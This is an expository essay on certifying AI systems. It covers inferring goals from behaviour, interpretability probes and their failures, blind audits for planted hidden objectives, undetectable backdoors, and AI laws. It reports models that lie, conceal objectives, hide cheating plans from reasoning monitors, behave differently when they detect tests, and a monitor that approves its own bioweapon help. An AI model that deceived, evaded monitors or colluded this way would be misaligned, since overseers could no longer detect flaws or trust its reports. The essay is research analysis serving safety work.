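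An observer can infer more about a machine's goals by assuming that it plans in a particular way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents that balance reward against keeping their choices varied. They show that an observer can identify such an agent's rewards by seeing it pursue them in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience. A complete input-output function could show how the machine behaves in different environments, but the observer would still have to assume how it plans. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most methods for inferring rewards from behaviour use one of three standard assumptions about planning. All three essentially treat the agent as optimal apart from some noise, which is wrong in most real situations.

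### Choosing the simplest explanation

When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, the habit is probably the simplest explanation of the machine that picks A. The rational and anti-rational explanations are about equally simple, because adding a couple of minus signs to one gives the other.

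Their argument for policies in general has three steps:

1. Any planner and reward function together produce the policy, since one only has to run the planner on the rewards. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. Given a program for the policy, a few extra lines are enough to write an explanation of each kind in the table. For the rational version, one can give a reward of 1 to whatever the machine does and 0 to everything else.
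3. All three explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.

A chess program that searches for winning moves has a corresponding "habit" that has no goal and always plays whatever move the program would play. An examiner who has only the input-output function cannot see what is inside the program, and so cannot confirm the natural objection that the habit is a trick because it still contains the goal of winning.

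The explanation we would accept for a person's behaviour is probably longer than these, because it has to describe the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good explanation would have to separate the effect of the digits on each offer from the effect of liking the product. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the right explanation was a single symbol.

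They conclude that observers need *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share many such assumptions. It is less clear that these apply to machines. A developer could assume instead that training makes a machine good at pursuing whatever it values. That is plausible, but it relies on knowledge of the machine's training as well as its behaviour.

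### When the differences matter

Some differences between reward functions are harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change which policy is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which differences various kinds of data cannot resolve, and for which uses those differences do not matter. If a developer only wants to compute the best policy for the environment the data came from, the ambiguity in most kinds of data is harmless.

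One exception is data from a perfectly consistent judge who only ranks behaviours. The rankings may show that A is better than B and B is better than C, but not whether B is better than an even chance of A or C. A judge who makes more mistakes when two options are close in value reveals more, because the error rate shows how far apart the options are. Inferring those distances requires unlimited data and a known pattern of mistakes.

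The ambiguity can do much more harm when the environment changes. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a bridge and arrives early half the time and late half the time. If it maximises its average reward, its behaviour depends only on the average reward for crossing. Say this is 1. The reward could be 1 whether the robot is early or late, or it could be 126 for arriving early and −124 for arriving late. Roadworks then make the robot late nine times out of ten. The average stays at 1 under the first reward function, but under the second it becomes

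0.1 × 126 − 0.9 × 124 = −99.

Skalse and colleagues prove that similar reward functions exist with any value in place of −99, wherever the change affects the results of an action. A reward function learned in a simulator may therefore be useless in the real world if the two differ in enough places. This result holds only if the reward depends on where an action leads. An examiner who also knew what the robot would do during the roadworks could tell these two reward functions apart, but only by assuming that the robot chooses well.

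### What success reveals about the environment

The idea that control requires knowledge is older than machine learning. A theorem by Conant and Ashby (1970) is often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". But the theorem allows a regulator that does the same thing in every situation, and such a regulator is barely a model of the system. A commenter on *Clarifying the agent like structure problem* makes a similar point about nuclear bombs, which reliably produce the same end state without adapting to their surroundings.

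Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, therefore consider agents that succeed at many different tasks. They make four assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states never change.
- The agent can see the current state, has at least two possible actions and does not choose at random.
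- Someone gives the agent a goal, which is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*.
- For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Their theorem is that an algorithm can use the agent's choices alone to calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

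|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The estimates for all states and actions together form a *world model*, which anyone could use to simulate the environment.

The algorithm offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it with probability 0.3, and the agent must push it 100 times. The agent's first move commits it to one of two goals, that the door opens at most r times or more than r times. When r is 29, "more than 29" is likelier, but when r is 30, "at most 30" is likelier. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 30, which reveals that the probability is about 30/100. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, and the formula limits how far off the switch can be.

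For P = 0.3 and n = 101, the estimate of P from a perfect agent is off by at most about 0.065. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives the same error bound if n is 1,001. Even a mediocre agent must therefore contain accurate information if it can handle very long tasks. Relative errors can be much larger for rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 101, the error can be 0.0045, more than four times P itself. An agent could meet the requirement while treating a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible, which is a serious limitation for a safety certificate.

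An agent that pursues only immediate goals can choose perfectly without revealing anything about these probabilities. To open the door on its next move, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The average error in the extracted probabilities was:

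| Greatest goal depth used | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the fourth assumption, but the algorithm still recovered a fairly accurate model from the more experienced ones. Using goals deeper than 50 hardly improved accuracy, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own limited knowledge. The researchers had built an explicit world model into every agent, but the algorithm had no access to it, so the experiment shows that the extraction works. It does not test whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

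### Changed environments and uncertain agents

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had earlier proved a related theorem about agents that adapt to changes in their environment. One of their examples is a doctor who assesses patients' risks and moves to a ward where everyone has received a new treatment. The theorem covers changes that alter individual variables in ways that do not depend on the others, as well as random mixtures of these changes. If an agent knows what has changed and still makes the best decision after every such change, an examiner can reconstruct the causes and effects among all the variables that influence the outcome, including hidden ones.

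This theorem assumes that the examiner knows what the agent is trying to achieve and that the agent's decision does not affect those variables. It also excludes rare cases in which a variable's effects exactly cancel out. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, errors in the reconstruction grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss weak causal links.

Adapting to changed environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals does. An agent that can only pursue new goals may not know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

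Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions behind the world-model theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the whole state. For agents that choose at random, the result requires δ to be below one half. Otherwise an agent could toss a coin on every either-or bet and still achieve half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing.

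*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average. Suppose an agent bets on whether an event with a 90% chance will happen. Betting the wrong way gives a 10% chance of success, which is 89% below the best possible. If the agent's average shortfall on such bets is 5%, it can bet the wrong way at most about 5.6% of the time. But if the agent cannot see the whole state, these bets may show only which outcome is more likely, because it would bet the same way on a 60% chance. Nayebi therefore offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. With ten suitably spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05.

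Success at a single goal reveals much less. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the information that an optimal policy for one goal contains about the environment equals the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits. A full model of such an environment would need a set of probabilities for each of the 100 combinations of state and action.

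### What behaviour implies about the inside

The algorithm of Richens and colleagues uses only the agent's policy, so it would work equally well on an enormous table with the same policy, like Block's machine with its stored conversations. Containing a world model, in the theorem's sense, is therefore a semantic trait. Richens and colleagues note that they have not shown that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* also notes that real machines lack the memory for a complete table, but the theorem does not show what they use instead.

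Behaviour can still show that some of a machine's internal states must differ, as it did for the two-state lamp. Nayebi proves a similar result about memory. Suppose two different histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a high chance of success. If an agent's memory is the same after both histories, it will bet badly after at least one of them. An agent that performs well enough must therefore remember the difference. The result applies only to differences that the tasks test.

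All of this is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann. Richens and colleagues compare three problems that involve an environment, a goal and a policy. Planning finds a policy from the environment and the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from the environment and the policy. Their algorithm recovers the environment from the policy and the goal. This works because the examiner chooses the goal and can measure how often the agent achieves it. Nobody can measure how well a machine achieves its own goal without knowing that goal. If an agent carries out every instruction well, the examiner can learn what it knows about the stiff door, but not whether it values obedience or follows instructions out of habit.

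### Does the ambiguity matter if the behaviour is right?

The ambiguity affects a certificate about a machine's reasons, such as one stating that a hospital's model allocates organs based on medical need. A certificate that covers only behaviour is unaffected, because all three machines in the first table are equally suitable for a buyer who wants a machine that always picks A.

The difference in goals also matters if someone alters the machine. Suppose an engineer gives all three machines a new planner that always picks the highest reward. The rational machine still picks A. The anti-rational machine switches to B, because B has the higher reward under its own reward function. The third machine has no preference and could pick either. The three machines had the same input-output function before the upgrade, so complete knowledge of that function would not have been enough to predict which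 of them would change.

Developers usually retrain a neural network instead of replacing its planner, but the same problem can arise. Two networks that give the same output for every input can have different weights, so the same further training can affect them differently. A certificate based solely on complete knowledge of behaviour therefore applies only until the next retraining. Learning during use does not create this problem if the function covers the machine's whole history of inputs, because that history includes the data it learns from.

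A machine's program may reveal a goal that its behaviour leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker hand in which Alice has strong cards, but Bob has been playing as if his were even stronger. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he probably has the better hand. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the program would show which goal Alice had, as long as the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented that chance.

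## What does inspecting the internals add, and where does it fail?

Unlike Alice's program, a trained neural network has no labelled variables. As it processes a text, it produces *activations*, long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. An examiner has to work out what these numbers represent, and the study of how to do this is called *interpretability*. Its methods have exposed flaws that ordinary questioning missed, but none can yet show that a model has no flaws.

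### Probes

A *linear probe* is a formula that turns an activation into a score. Researchers fit it to examples whose answers they know. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which average (1, 2) when a model is honest and (3, 1) when it is deceptive.

1. Subtract the honest average from the deceptive one. The result, (2, −1), is the direction from honest to deceptive.
2. Score a new activation (x, y) by calculating 2x − y. The honest average scores 0 and the deceptive average scores 5.
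3. Choose a threshold, such as 2.5. The activation (2.5, 1) scores 4, so the probe flags it.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Another common method, logistic regression, finds the boundary that best separates the two groups.

The examples should differ in honesty and in as little else as possible. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes pairs of examples designed by Apollo Research. In each pair, a user asks for a fact, and the model's instructions tell it to be honest in one example and deceptive in the other. Both replies begin with the same words, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", and stop before the end. The probe uses only the activations for those words, so any difference between them must come from the instructions.

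A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups in data like these. That information may be about something that merely accompanies deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes probes that failed to distinguish lying from negation, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" activated similar neurons. The model also may not use the information the probe finds.

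### Steering and ablation

Researchers test whether a direction affects behaviour by changing the activations while the model is running. *Steering* adds the direction to an activation. In the example, adding (2, −1) to the honest average gives (3, 1), the deceptive average. *Ablation* removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction. It turns the flagged activation (2.5, 1) into (0.9, 1.8), which scores 0. If either change alters the model's behaviour, the direction has some causal effect, at least when researchers intervene.

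The direction in a model's activations that best detects a behaviour may not be the one that changes it most. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was better at detecting deception, while the difference between average activations was better at steering it. For sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim, the reverse was true. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model acts on what the probe detects.

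Examiners can use these methods to deal with evaluation awareness. They find a direction in the model's activations that separates tests from ordinary use, suppress it, and run the same test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour increased, so the original results had probably been too favourable. But the new results don't directly measure behaviour in ordinary use either, because the suppressed direction might also carry other information, such as that a request is suspicious. Interfering with activations can also change behaviour simply by damaging the model. Suppressing random directions of the same size helps check for damage, but it cannot show what else the chosen direction represents.

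### Features and descriptions

A probe can find only what somebody has thought to look for, but a *sparse autoencoder* can suggest what to investigate. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called *features*, from a very long list. People or AI systems label each feature by studying the texts that activate it most. An examiner can then enter a new text and get a list of the labelled features it activates. The labels may be wrong, however. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that features labelled as deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying, although features showed some clear patterns in tests about insider trading.

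Some researchers study individual neurons, which requires no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used this approach to study *unlearning*, training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A behavioural test could easily miss this, because a model that still has the knowledge may give the same answers as one that has lost it.

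Other tools turn activations into words. The *logit lens* applies the model's last step, which converts activations into predictions of the next word, to an earlier layer. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved a related tool, the Jacobian lens, partly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings. An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about activations in ordinary language.

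Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that checks descriptions by trying to reverse them:

1. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. Another copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the two copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

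A close match shows that the description contains a good deal of information about the activation, but some of its sentences may still be false because the training rewards only accurate reconstruction of the activation. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but did not mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with independent methods, which is necessary if a description is to support a certificate.

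### Searching for planted objectives

In a blind audit, one group plants a flaw in a model and other groups try to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to exploit supposed flaws in *reward models*, the programs that grade a model's replies during training. For example, the model had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes. It had also learned to conceal its objective.

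Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the team that failed could only send the model messages. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the result does not show how much the internals contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide better evidence. On an automated benchmark that also involved a deliberately misaligned model, AI investigators using the group's description tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed without the training data.

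A larger study favoured behavioural methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. An AI investigator could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows the results without an additional tool, with each of the three best tools, and with one that made the results worse.

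| Additional tool | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text | No | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| The investigator supplies the start of the reply | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

For each of the three best tools, a second AI generated many different prompts. Without the second AI, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

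These figures measure how well a particular investigator used each tool, and some of the failures were the investigator's. A sparse autoencoder showed features about programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator did not work out what they meant. Steering towards honesty made models admit to misconduct they had not committed, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. Internal evidence sometimes helped a lot. For one version of a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the same kind of tool raised the number of successful audits from one in 16 to eight in 16.

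Every model in the study had a hidden behaviour, yet even the best tool missed it in 42% of runs. A single audit that finds no hidden behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

### Lie detectors outside their training examples

Apollo's probes produced some of the most promising results for internal evidence. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested them on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in situations such as concealing insider trading. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives the probes' AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive reply above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes reportedly caught 95 to 99% of deceptive replies with a false-positive rate of 1%.

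That detection rate was too high. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found an error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the headline detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%. A wrong threshold would not affect the AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks replies.

A probe that detects 73% of lies can still raise many false alarms if lies are rare. If one reply in 10,000 were deceptive, the probe would flag about 73 deceptive replies and 10,000 honest ones in every million, so most of the work would be checking the flagged replies.

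Probes are also less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on four language models instructed to deceive. With as much data and access as the experiment allowed, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie but only 0.67 on other kinds. On data from two of the models, the probes did no better than chance at detecting lies in which a model changed its answer under pressure. More training examples usually made the probes slightly worse on unfamiliar lies, perhaps because they fit details specific to the familiar ones.

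Internals still helped detect the familiar kind of lie. Adding the layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and deeper layers added at most 0.01 each. But internal access hardly helped in estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, because an examiner can estimate that difference from the classifier's outputs by asking more questions.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied models trained to lie. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it passes. A probe like Apollo's scored 0.85 on models told to lie but 0.52 on models trained to lie, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the activations still contained some signal even though its threshold for flagging lies no longer worked. A new probe, which reads activations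 as the model answers "did you lie in the last message?", scored 0.81 on models told to lie and 0.65 on models trained to lie.

More encouragingly, across 31 models told to lie, every detector tended to work better on the more capable ones. Nobody knows whether this also holds for models that learn to lie during training.

### Models built to have the flaw

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need examples they know to be genuine deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the lack of clear examples undermines existing evaluations. Most studies therefore use *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to have a flaw.

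A model organism may not have the flaw its makers intended. If training makes a model claim that the sky is green, it might believe this, or it might repeat the words as a reflex. In either case, it isn't asserting something it believes to be false, so it isn't lying in the usual sense. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

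Researchers planted in one of their own models the belief that the user was female. When asked to translate a sentence into French, the model used feminine forms, and its written reasoning explained why. When the user asked directly, it denied having any information about their gender. The denial combined with the translation and reasoning is better evidence of a lie than the denial alone. But showing that a model believes something other than what it says is a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only for lies they can already detect.

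The way researchers train a model organism also affects how well the tools work. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two models that showed the same planted habit about 71% of the time. One chatted normally and the other repeated itself. The logit lens produced words related to the habit more often for the model that chatted normally. Across 19 such models, it worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

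A damaged model organism can therefore make a tool look worse than it is. Other model organisms probably make tools look better than they are, because training a model on a narrow topic can leave obvious traces in its activations. A flaw that arises gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace. Nobody knows how these effects balance out for the models people use.

### One network, several explanations

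Even a complete record of a network's activity may fit more than one account of what the network is doing. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. It computes h = ReLU(a + b) and k = ReLU(a + b − 1), then outputs h − 2k, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

One explanation is that the network counts the inputs that are 1 and subtracts 2 if both are. Here h is the count and k indicates whether both inputs are 1. Another explanation is that the network computes whether at least one input is 1, which is h − k, and whether both are, which is k, then subtracts the second result from the first. Both explanations match every number inside the network. They also predict the same output if somebody changes h or k, because (h − k) − k equals h − 2k.

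*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) searched small networks trained on logical functions and found many cases where different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, or where a single part could have several interpretations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions, a researcher can match any network to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the matching may be. The paper also reports perfect matches for language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

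A researcher can rule out such matches by allowing only simple ones, such as those that treat each concept as a direction. But this assumes something about how networks represent concepts, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer must assume something about how an agent plans. The choice between accounts often doesn't matter for a behavioural certificate, since either account of the tiny network would support a correct proof about its outputs, like the short proofs described earlier. It matters more for a certificate about the machine's reasons.

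Certifying that a network has good values is also hard because there is no agreed structural definition of a value. A value could be a score that the network uses to compare options, a direction that changes its choices when researchers steer along it, or a pattern spread across many small parts. A network could have a value under one of these definitions but not the others. A lie detector would not settle whether a model's values are good. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has harmful goals but is not aware enough of them to report them.

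Examiners can make narrower claims. For a hospital's model that allocates organs, they could find the directions in its activations that represent medical need and religion, and change each in turn. If only changing medical need affects who receives an organ, that is evidence about the model's reasons in the cases they tried, but it would not show that the model values fairness.

### Flaws that nobody can find efficiently

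A *backdoor* is a planted flaw that lets someone with a secret key control a network's answer by making small changes to the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that even an inspector with all the weights cannot, in practice, detect some backdoors.

Their theorem covers networks trained with *random Fourier features*. The first layer of such a network contains random numbers, and training adjusts only the layer after it. A dishonest developer can plant a backdoor in such a network so that no efficient algorithm, even with all the weights and the training data, can tell the network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

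The theorem depends on two assumptions:

- The developer controls the random numbers, and the inspector cannot check how the developer chose them.
- No efficient algorithm can solve a problem called *continuous learning with errors*, which is related to the lattice problems used in cryptography.

Another of their theorems concerns inspectors who can only send inputs and observe outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, these inspectors cannot efficiently find even one input on which an honest network of any kind and its backdoored version give different answers.

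Unlike Rice's theorem, these results limit only efficient inspection. Trying every input would reveal the backdoor but take far too long. The result for inspectors with the weights covers a simple kind of network and a developer who cheats on purpose. If the assumptions are correct, access to the weights cannot guarantee that an inspector will find every flaw, though accidental flaws in chatbots may still be detectable. Drawing the random numbers in public would block this particular attack, but the inspector would then have to supervise the training as well as examine the finished network.

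### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this text doesn't require access to the weights, so researchers usually count it as black-box evidence. But the model also uses the text to compute what comes next, so it may be better evidence than an explanation the model gives afterwards, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it adds.

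In tests by Cooney and colleagues, an AI judge that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on models trained to lie, well above that of any probe. The comparison favoured the judge because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised an OpenAI model when its reasoning revealed plans to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide its plans and kept cheating, so the researchers recommend against putting strong pressure of this kind on written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes an accidental case. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's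 written reasoning. Shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An examiner who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A model may also need to write out less of its reasoning as it becomes more capable. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective.

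Internal evidence can sometimes reveal changes that a model's output does not show. For example, Seth and Sankarapu describe an experiment in which probes showed that a model's tendency to refuse a request fell sharply partway through its reasoning, before it answered. A model's written reasoning can also be mistaken even when the model is not hiding anything, as when Claude Mythos 5 described real systems as part of a simulation.

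### Can internal evidence stand alone?

In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the Deception Team at the research organisation FAR.AI (2026) makes a strong case for inspecting a model's internals. The team argues that a model needs to keep track of the truth to maintain a consistent lie, so its activations must contain evidence of the deception even if its outputs contain none. The team built a model that always used the word "incidentally" when answering physics questions and denied having this goal unless the user gave a password.

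FAR.AI also points out that a powerful AI monitor might cooperate with the model it is checking. Another of its models accurately judged the safety of nearly all transcripts, but approved its own replies when they helped with bioweapons. A linear probe has no goals, so nobody can persuade it to cooperate. However, the team concedes that probes may miss information that does not lie along a simple direction, and may handle unfamiliar situations worse than language models do.

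The argument is plausible for a model that plans its lies. It is a reason to expect evidence somewhere in the activations, but it gives an examiner no way to recognise that evidence. The poor results on unfamiliar lies show how difficult recognising it can be.

*Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, as optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but he says that failing to demonstrate it "tells us little". Current tools explain only part of what a network does, and a flaw could be in the rest. Nanda thinks that no current line of research will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but that interpretability would be worth the investment if it helped with less powerful systems.

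He has continued to work on interpretability with more modest aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues explain that their team has moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to practical safety problems. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the case studies that influenced him.

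*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises a different problem, that of convincing other people. It considers a tool that reports a harmful plan when people can see nothing wrong with the model's actions. Even if the tool has strong support, the paper doubts that its report would persuade decision-makers to do something costly, such as withdrawing the model. Redwood recommends using internal evidence to find an input on which the model does something visibly bad, or to help explain an action people have already seen. Examiners would have to limit the search, because a determined enough search might make any model look misaligned.

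This standard is reasonable for withdrawing a certificate of harmlessness but less useful for issuing one. A model that behaves well may still have a hidden objective, and searching its internals cannot rule one out because the tools often miss them.

Anthropic's interpretability team has taken a position between these views. Lindsey says the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, but now prioritises research that could help with safety within 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team also investigates incidents such as the attacks on real computer systems, where the behaviour has already shown that something went wrong and the internals can help explain why.

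## What do laws and auditors ask to have certified?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, two of the main laws on advanced AI, require developers to test their models, manage the risks and disclose what they did. Neither requires proof that a model is harmless or has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu overstate what these two laws demand when they argue that governments now require safety claims that behavioural tests cannot verify, though they are right about the limits of the tests.

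### The wording of two laws

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those powerful or widely used enough to threaten public health, safety or fundamental rights across the EU. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A developer can show compliance by following an approved code of practice.

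California's SB-53 became law in September 2025. Its strictest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in one of several listed ways, such as a model evading its developer's control. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

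The law does not require the company to hire an outside evaluator. An earlier version would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but only to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. Another Assembly analysis describes the bill as "very light-touch".

Both laws therefore mainly regulate what the developer does. An inspector could certify that a company had met its duties under either law without certifying that its model was safe. SB-53 treats deception as something to report. A developer has 15 days to tell the state if its model deceives it to escape monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

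SB-53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company that announced without good evidence that its model could never escape control could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if either of two things is true:

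- An independent party cannot repeat the check under comparable conditions.
- The evidence does not support the step from what the developer found to what the developer claims.

Gray Swan's claims about cheating rates may be true, but they are fragile because nobody else can rerun its private scenarios.

The *audit gap* is the difference between the access needed for the evidence a rule accepts and the access outside verifiers can usually get. Seth and Sankarapu measure both on a scale with five steps, which are questioning the model, reading its documentation, partial access to its internals, full access, and inspection by a state with special powers. Of the 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks they assessed, 16 are rated amber, meaning that special arrangements could provide the necessary access, and three are red, meaning that this access is not in wide use. Singapore's AI Verify,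 a set of tests and a questionnaire, is part amber and part green, which means that verifiers already have the access they need. A United Nations resolution has no rating.

These ratings have several weaknesses. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. Eight of the amber entries accept evidence that requires only questioning the model, which is the lowest step on the scale, so by the paper's own definition they cannot have a gap. SB-53 is rated red even though the evidence it accepts consists of test results and documents. A diagram in the paper also places SB-53's requirements at a deeper level of access than the table does. Seth and Sankarapu justify the red rating by saying that the law requires claims about the absence of hidden objectives, but the law never mentions hidden objectives. They also wrongly state that SB-53 has no civil penalties,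 and they count four red entries when their table has three.

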